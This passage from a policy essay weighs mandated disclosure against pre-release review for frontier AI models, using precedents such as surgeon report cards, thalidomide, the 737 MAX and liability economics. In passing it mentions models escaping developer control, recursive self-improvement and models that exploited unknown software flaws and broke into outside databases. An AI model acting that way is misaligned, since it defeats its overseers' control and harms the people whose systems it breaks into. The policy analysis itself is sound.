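Some of the reported decline may not have happened. Factories supply the figures themselves, and Bui describes quality checks on only about 50 plants. The EPA's air monitors did not always show reductions as large as those factories reported. Errors can also make a factory look worse than it is. An apparent hot spot of cancer-causing air in Portland turned out not to exist when ProPublica sent a reporter to investigate. But *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahren, Iverson and colleagues, 2014), a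 study of a 2001 change in the EPA's rules, found signs that lead reporting had become more accurate.

Measuring releases in pounds also caused trouble, because chemicals differ in toxicity. Suppose a factory releases 1,000 pounds of a mild solvent and one pound of a chemical that is 5,000 times as toxic. If it halves its solvent releases, its total in pounds falls by about half, but its toxicity-weighted total falls by only 8 percent. Something like this may have happened nationally. Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp, in *Information Disclosure Policy*, found that states' efforts to publicise the raw data reduced the pounds released but had little effect on health risks.

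### Heart surgery report cards

In December 1990, New York began publishing hospitals' death rates after coronary bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient can see warning signs that the states' data do not include.

When a state publishes surgeons' death rates, surgeons can improve their results by turning away very sick patients. Suppose a surgeon sees 90 routine patients, of whom 1 percent will die after surgery, and 10 very sick ones, of whom 20 percent will die with surgery and 40 percent without it. If the state's risk adjustment doesn't account for what makes the second group so sick, the surgeon's reported death rate falls when he refuses to operate on them.

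| | Operates on everyone | Refuses the sickest |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths after surgery | 2.9 of 100 patients | 0.9 of 90 patients |
| Published death rate | 2.9% | 1% |
| Expected deaths among all 100 patients | 2.9 | 4.9 |

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) looked for this behaviour in national data on elderly patients from 1987 to 1994, comparing changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states. The study also followed everyone admitted with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery, because surgeons could not choose who had a heart attack.

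Bypass patients in the two states became healthier relative to those elsewhere, by roughly 4 to 5 percent on measures of their past hospital care, while heart attack patients did not. Surgeons performed more bypasses, but all of the increase went to healthier patients. Among sicker heart attack patients, the share who returned to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4 percent. The evidence on deaths was weaker and depended on when Dranove and colleagues assumed the New York report cards took effect. One benefit was that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, but Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards left patients worse off overall, at least in the short run.

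Other researchers have reached more favorable conclusions. Earlier studies found dramatic improvements in New York, but they counted only patients who had surgery, so they would have missed those surgeons refused. *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes* (Kelham, Wragg and Jones, 2019) says systematic reviews suggest that public reporting mostly helps and may reduce deaths, but the individual studies disagree widely. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) also describes modest improvements, along with surgeons' avoidance of high-risk cases.

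Report cards can also work without changing patients' choices. Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality when Motivation is Intrinsic*, studied Pennsylvania surgeons who learned from the report cards how they compared with their colleagues. They responded four times as strongly to this news as to the prospect of gaining or losing patients. Engineers at an AI company might similarly want to fix a weakness once they see a competitor has done better, even if no customer notices.

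Selection is the greater danger for AI, because SB 53 lets developers choose their own tests. A surgeon who wants better published results has to find healthier patients, but Alder, the imaginary developer, can lower its model's published success rate at hacking by giving the model less time or a harder target. A law could prevent some of this by requiring every developer to run the same test under the same conditions.

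### The case that disclosure usually fails

Law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and a later book, *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), that mandated disclosure is mostly a mistake. They criticize documents such as loan terms, privacy policies and medical consent forms, which lawmakers hope will help ordinary people make unfamiliar decisions.

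Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that people do not read disclosure documents, that many who try cannot understand them, and that those who understand them often still don't know what to do. Simpler language helps less than reformers expect, because a mortgage is complicated even when described in plain words. Each new disclosure also leaves people with less attention for the others. Lawmakers keep adding them because disclosure costs the government little, offends few people and looks like a solution. Ben-Shahar and Schneider consider this harmful because a disclosure requirement can take the place of a rule that would work.

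Their argument is convincing for ordinary chatbot users, who will not read a long system card, but much weaker for specialist readers. The short seller who studied Enron's footnotes was looking for that kind of long, detailed document, and an attorney general can use a false statement in a report even if no customer has read it.

The worry that disclosure replaces stronger rules is harder to dismiss, because California enacted SB 53 instead of the stricter SB 1047. But the governor had already vetoed SB 1047, so the alternative to SB 53 may have been no law.

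### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

The most famous success of direct review came when an FDA reviewer declined to approve thalidomide. A German company began selling the drug as a sedative in 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell it in the United States. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the evidence of safety was poor. She kept the 1938 law's 60-day review period from running out by repeatedly telling the company that its application was incomplete.

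In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. The drug harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA counted 17 cases in the United States, where the company had given doctors samples for trials.

Kelsey did not know that thalidomide caused birth defects when she first rejected the application. She only had to find that the company had not shown the drug to be safe, and the law let her wait for better evidence. But much of that evidence came from harm to patients in other countries. A regulator that delays an AI model could also learn from its use elsewhere, unless the first serious accident is a catastrophe that crosses borders.

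Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman tried to estimate the cost of this law in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). The number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year before the law to about 16 a year after it. Peltzman used the earlier relationship between new drugs and market size to predict how many there would have been without the law, and he attributed the whole drop to the law. He concluded that patients lost much more from missing good drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones, with a net loss equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug purchases.

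Critics have disputed both halves of Peltzman's calculation. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain, which did not yet require proof of effectiveness. Their comparison suggests that the law reduced innovation, but by less than Peltzman thought.

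Peltzman also used doctors' continued prescribing as one measure of whether the older drugs worked. That is a poor measure, because many patients recover anyway and the drug gets the credit. The FDA reviewed the drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, including many that doctors had been prescribing for years.

### Faster reviews

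By the 1980s the main complaint about the FDA was that it approved drugs too slowly. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency agreed to target dates for its decisions. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Much of the earlier delay therefore seems to have come from a shortage of staff, which suggests that a well-funded agency reviewing AI could also work much faster than a poorly funded one.

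The deadlines may have made drug approvals less safe. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) found that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to have safety problems later, including withdrawal from the market. FDA staff disputed the data, and few drugs are withdrawn, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The finding is still a reason for caution about the deadline in the American AI Security Act.

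### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that relied on a single sensor at a time and could push the plane's nose down automatically. Late in development, Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful, and important FAA officials did not learn of the change. The FAA certified the plane in March 2017. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings set off the software on two flights. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

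Investigators for a House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, long enough to lose the plane. Several Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew this, but none told the FAA. Like the auditors in Gujarat, they depended on the company they were checking.

The FAA also made mistakes. After the first crash, its staff estimated that without a fix the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency warned pilots but let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

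A committee of experts appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the FAA's delegation system was sound, and flying had become extremely safe while the FAA was using it. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Congress kept delegation in 2020 but gave the FAA more control over the employees who do the delegated work.

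An AI agency with few testers would also be tempted to rely on developers' staff, and *Certified Safe* would leave the experiments to the developer. The 737 MAX case shows that such a regulator must at least be told about every late change and be able to question the people who ran the tests without their managers present.

Review also needs a penalty for lying, because without fraud liability a company has much less to fear from misleading its reviewer. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it in compensation to airlines.

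### Which conditions does frontier AI meet?

Disclosure changed behaviour most clearly where people could understand a simple measure and choose again the next day. Review worked best where testers could measure the important outcomes before sale. Both tools improve faster when failures show up quickly, because people can see that a grade or test was wrong.

| Condition | Where it holds | Does frontier AI meet it? |
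|---|---|---|
| A simple measure | A letter grade in a restaurant window | Partly. Days of testing are easy to report, but danger is not |
| Repeated choices by the people at risk | Diners, who eat out often | Customers can switch models, but bystanders cannot |
| Harms that show quickly | Deaths soon after heart surgery | Often for break-ins and faulty products, but not for rare catastrophes |
| Outcomes that testers can measure before sale | Common side effects in a drug trial | Partly for hacking skill, poorly for behaviour in ordinary use |

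Even a simple measure is less useful when its readers want different things. Leslie warned in an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that grades would work less well for health insurers than for restaurants, because some customers want low prices and others want the best care. He also expected insurers to try to raise their grades even where the criteria suited them badly. A single safety grade for AI models would have both problems, since a hospital and a software company worry about different failures.

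Hacking comes closest to meeting the conditions. Testers can measure how far a model gets in a simulated attack, victims often discover a real attack within days or weeks, and large customers can switch to another supplier. Published results and government tests should both work reasonably well for this risk.

The conditions are much worse for a model that might escape its developer's control or help someone start a pandemic. The people at risk are mostly bystanders, like the factory's neighbours, and there may be no series of small accidents to learn from. The toxics inventory suggests that publishing reports on such risks will help mainly if governments use them to write rules. The most useful precedent for review is Kelsey's decision on thalidomide. She could not have predicted what the drug would do, but the law required the company to show that it was safe.

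## When a review is worth its cost

Kelsey's delay looks wise because thalidomide turned out to be dangerous. A legislature has to decide whether to require reviews before anyone knows which products are dangerous, and most products will probably be safe. Economists have worked out some conditions under which reviewing products in advance is better than making companies pay for the harm afterwards.

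### Shavell's four conditions

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compared safety regulation with liability, which makes whoever causes an accident compensate the victims. He identified four things that determine which works better:

- whether the government or the company knows more about the risk
- whether the company could pay for all the harm
- whether the company might escape a lawsuit
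- how much each system costs to run.

He concluded that liability suits most ordinary accidents, while serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct controls.

The first condition partly favours liability. A company that expects to pay for accidents chooses its own precautions, which is an advantage if it understands the risk best. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) describes a regulator who cannot tell companies apart and so sets one standard for all of them. Safe companies then spend too much on precautions and dangerous ones too little. Frontier developers know their models far better than officials do, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adds that some of this knowledge is hard to convey even when the law requires companies to share it.

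But officials may know things that developers don't, such as which criminals are trying to make a weapon. They may also be able to recognise poor safety work without knowing how to prescribe something better. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules for them.

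Liability doesn't always avoid the need for expertise either. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) points out that under a negligence rule, a court has to decide how much care would have been enough. For an AI developer, that means deciding how much testing it should have done. Under strict liability, the court doesn't have to decide this, because the company pays however careful it was. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) notes that scholars often recommend strict liability because it is more predictable and reduces litigation.

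The second condition favours regulation for the largest risks, because a developer cannot pay more than it owns. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that competition for market share and overconfident founders make developers even less careful. He thinks compulsory insurance could help, because an insurer with its own money at stake can monitor a developer and charge more for bad practices. Trout works for an AI insurance company, but he does not think the market will do this by itself. He wants a law that encourages a specialised insurer, preferably one that the developers own jointly, and stops each developer from insuring itself through a subsidiary. Even that insurer could not come close to paying for a $20 trillion disaster.

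A developer is more likely to escape a lawsuit when the harm is hard to trace. The Hugging Face intrusion was traceable to OpenAI within days, but if someone used several chatbots to plan a biological attack, the victims might never find out which ones had helped. Shavell's remedy is to raise damages to offset the chance of escape, so a company that pays for only one in four of the accidents it causes should pay four times the harm when it is caught. This doesn't work well for catastrophes. A developer with a 1 in 20 chance of being held responsible for a $100 billion disaster would have to pay $2 trillion if it were, which is more than Anthropic was worth at its offering price.

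The fourth condition is less clear. Unlike liability, regulation costs money every year, even if nobody is hurt. But Shavell cites estimates that lawsuits cost, on average, at least a dollar for every dollar that victims receive. If victims of an AI disaster won just $1 billion, the legal costs could pay for the review team estimated earlier, at $40 million a year, for 25 years.

For everyday harms, the conditions mostly favour liability. If a coding agent deletes a customer's files, the customer knows who is responsible and the developer can afford to pay. Catastrophes differ mainly in the second and third conditions.

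A disclosure duty changes some of these conditions by giving officials some of the developer's knowledge and creating a written record that can help victims prove their case. But it doesn't help a developer pay for a disaster larger than its assets, which is the main reason to consider review as well.

Shavell also found that combining regulation and liability is usually best. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it otherwise would, because the riskiest companies will exceed it to avoid paying damages. But if companies expect to pay for only a small part of the harm they cause, they will do no more than the standard requires. The regulator then has to set the standard as though liability did not exist.

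### When the developer is an optimist

Another reason to review models in advance, given in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), is that developers may sincerely underestimate the risk. Suppose a developer expects to earn $1 billion from a model that might cause a $100 billion disaster. The government puts the chance of disaster at 2 percent, for an expected loss of $2 billion. The developer puts the chance at 0.5 percent, for an expected loss of $500 million, so it will release the model even if it must pay for all the harm.

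The government could instead charge the developer in advance for the expected harm. But Guerreiro and colleagues show that the right charge depends on the developer's private beliefs, which the developer has a reason to lie about. They favour a two-stage review. The government first lets low-risk models go on sale and restricts the others to a limited number of users, then approves or withdraws the restricted models based on what it learns. They compare this to Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, which no law required.

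This result is weaker than it sounds because Guerreiro and colleagues measure social benefit by the government's beliefs, so a government that acts on those beliefs is bound to do well. If the developer is right about the risk, the same policy keeps a useful model off the market. The analysis also leaves out the fixed costs of testing. An earlier version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, found instead that neither approval nor compulsory testing was enough, and that combining testing with liability came close to the best outcome if tests were cheap.

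### A simple comparison

Whether a particular review is worthwhile depends on its costs as well as the harm it prevents. A review pays if

q × d × L > cost of delay + cost of false alarms + cost of staff

Here q is the chance that the release would cause a disaster, d is the chance that the review would prevent that disaster, and L is the loss the disaster would cause.

The numbers in the rest of this section are invented. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion and a review has a 30 percent chance of preventing it. Waiting for the review costs society $50 million. The review also wrongly blocks 1 safe model in 50, at a cost of $1 billion each time, or $20 million on average. The reviewers and the engineers who help them cost $2 million. The total is $72 million, so the review pays if

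q > $72 million ÷ (0.3 × $100 billion) = 0.24%

or about 1 in 400. That may sound like a tiny risk, but if a country has 30 such releases a year, it implies about a 7 percent chance of a disaster every year.

The table gives the value of q above which a $72 million review pays, for other losses and other levels of skill.

| Loss (L) | Review prevents 5% of disasters | Review prevents 30% | Review prevents 60% |
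|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Never pays | 24% | 12% |
| $10 billion | 14% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| $100 billion | 1.4% | 0.24% | 0.12% |
| $1 trillion | 0.14% | 0.024% | 0.012% |

A review that seems wasteful for a $10 billion risk can easily be worth its cost for a $1 trillion one. Better tests lower the size of risk that justifies a review, which is a reason to fund them before requiring reviews.

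Delay can matter just as much. If the delay cost $1 billion instead of $50 million, the review would be worth its cost only above 3.4 percent, or about 1 in 29. If government testers worked alongside the company's own and caused no delay, the review would be worth its cost above about 0.07 percent.

The hardest number to estimate is q. Earlier, two imaginary verifiers put the chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. With the original numbers, the first would expect the review to prevent $30 million of damage, less than half its cost, while the second would expect it to prevent $300 million. The formula can't determine which estimate is right, but to decide whether the review is worth its cost, the verifiers need to agree only on whether the chance is above or below 1 in 400.

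Even a worthwhile review would usually look like a mistake, because most blocked models would be harmless and nobody would see the disasters that were prevented. Suppose an agency reviews 4,000 models, of which 10 would cause a disaster. It stops 3 of those 10 and also blocks about 80 safe models. The reviews prevent $300 billion of damage at a cost of $288 billion, so they are just worth it, even though about 27 of every 28 blocked models are harmless.

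### How a weak test can do harm

A test that catches almost nothing still costs $72 million, and it can increase the risk if people trust it. Suppose that without a government review, a developer tests its model carefully and the chance of a disaster is 0.5 percent. If the government reviews the model, the developer does less testing and the chance rises to 0.8 percent. A review that prevents 30 percent of disasters lowers the chance to 0.56 percent, which is still higher than the original 0.5 percent.

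A review that prevents 30 percent of disasters does more harm than good if it raises the underlying risk by more than 43 percent. For a review that prevents only 5 percent, a rise of just over 5 percent is enough. Roosevelt had a similar worry about new securities, that federal action might be taken as a guarantee that they were sound. An agency could limit the harm by publishing what it tested and for how long, so that nobody mistakes a short cyber test for proof that a model is safe.

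A weak test can look good if an agency is judged only by the dangerous models it stops, and not also by the safe ones it blocks. An agency that blocked three in ten models at random would prevent 30 percent of disasters, just like the agency in the original example. But it would also block 30 percent of the safe models, so false alarms would cost $300 million per review instead of $20 million. Its reviews would be worth their cost only if q were above about 1.2 percent.

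### What disclosure would already have prevented

If a disclosure law is already in force, the benefit of a review is limited to the additional disasters it would prevent. Suppose disclosure removes 40 percent of the risk because developers fix some flaws before they have to report them. If the review prevents 30 percent of the remaining disasters, it is worthwhile only if the risk before disclosure was above 0.4 percent, or 1 in 250.

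The true threshold could be higher or lower. Disclosure may remove the dangers that are easiest to find, leaving reviewers with the hard ones. If they then catch only 20 percent, the threshold rises to 0.6 percent. But the developer's reports may also show reviewers where to look. If this helps them catch 50 percent, the threshold falls to 0.24 percent, the same as without disclosure.

Disclosure can also help an agency choose which models to review. Suppose 3 of a year's 30 models each have a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster, and the other 27 each have a 0.01 percent chance.

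| | Cost | Expected damage prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Review all 30 models | $2.16 billion | $1.88 billion |
| Review only the 3 risky models | $0.22 billion | $1.8 billion |

Reviewing every model costs more than it saves, but reviewing only the right three is well worth the cost. Officials need honest reports from developers to identify those three. Developers can avoid a review by understating a model's capabilities, so selective review depends heavily on the penalties for lying.

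### The argument for disclosure first

Nobody can fill in the formula for a real model with much confidence. This is the main reason to require disclosure before requiring approval, since disclosure can produce some of the missing evidence. Bommasani and colleagues recommended "evidence-generating policy" in their report for California because the science of testing AI is immature. They also warned that early choices can shape a technology and its regulation for a long time, so starting with the wrong rules could do lasting harm.

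Singer, Ziosi and colleagues apply this reasoning to SB 53 in their 2026 successor to the California report, and think the federal government can learn from California's experience. They also note that some risks are no longer hypothetical, since models have exploited unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases. They expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious.

Schuett and colleagues propose a similar sequence, but with more supervision at the start. Developers would first have to follow broad safety principles, with regulators and outside bodies closely watching how they did so, while the government urgently built up its expertise. More specific rules would follow as people learned what works. This is more demanding than SB 53 because officials would judge from the beginning whether a company's precautions were good enough.

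Incident reports can help officials estimate q, and comparing a model's test results with its later behaviour can help them estimate d. But a record of no disasters is weak evidence about q. To be 95 percent confident that q is below 0.24 percent, a government would need to see about 1,250 similar releases without a disaster. At 30 releases a year, that would take more than 40 years, and the models would have changed completely by then, so the useful evidence has to come from near misses and tests.

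### If the first clear evidence is a catastrophe

Critics of this sequence can reply that the first clear evidence may be a disaster. Carpenter and Ezell saw this danger in learning gradually.

Bommasani and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that policy should draw on simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries, as well as on harms that have already happened. This is sensible, but it works only if the government learns of near misses and acts on them. The Hugging Face intrusion, which California's emergency office thought fell outside SB 53, was the kind of near miss that should inform later rules.

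Waiting is also risky, even if no disaster happens. If q is 0.24 percent and there are 30 releases a year, a legislature that spends three years gathering evidence accepts about a 19 percent chance of a disaster in that time. Requiring reviews immediately would reduce this to about 14 percent if they prevented 30 percent of disasters, which is a real improvement but leaves most of the risk in place.

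The case for waiting is weakest when a release cannot be undone. The two-stage policy that Guerreiro and colleagues propose is valuable because the government can withdraw a model after learning more about it. If a developer publishes the model's weights, withdrawal is no longer possible, so they find that the government should allow or forbid the release based on what it knows at the time. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) also notes that tort law, which acts after the event, cannot prevent every harm.

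### Harm before release

Another objection is that both tools may apply too late in a model's life. Neither SB 53's public report nor the NSA review in the American AI Security Act would stop a model from causing harm during training or while only the company's staff were using it.

In the formula, a review before release prevents none of the disasters that happen earlier. If half of the total risk comes from training and internal use, a review that would prevent 30 percent of the remaining risk reduces the total by only 15 percent, so the threshold doubles from 0.24 to 0.48 percent. Release reports have the same limitation, which will get worse if developers keep their most capable models internal for longer.

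Singer, Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that California still has to deal with recursive self-improvement, much of which would happen before any release. SB 53's confidential summaries of internal risk are a start, but quarterly summaries could miss a model that was trained, used and replaced between two reports.

A law could instead require a report when training passes a computation threshold, and another before staff use the model for important work. Reviewing every internal model would be expensive, because developers make many versions that they never sell. Officials could read the reports first and review only the models that looked most dangerous, though they would need the power to pause internal use during a review.
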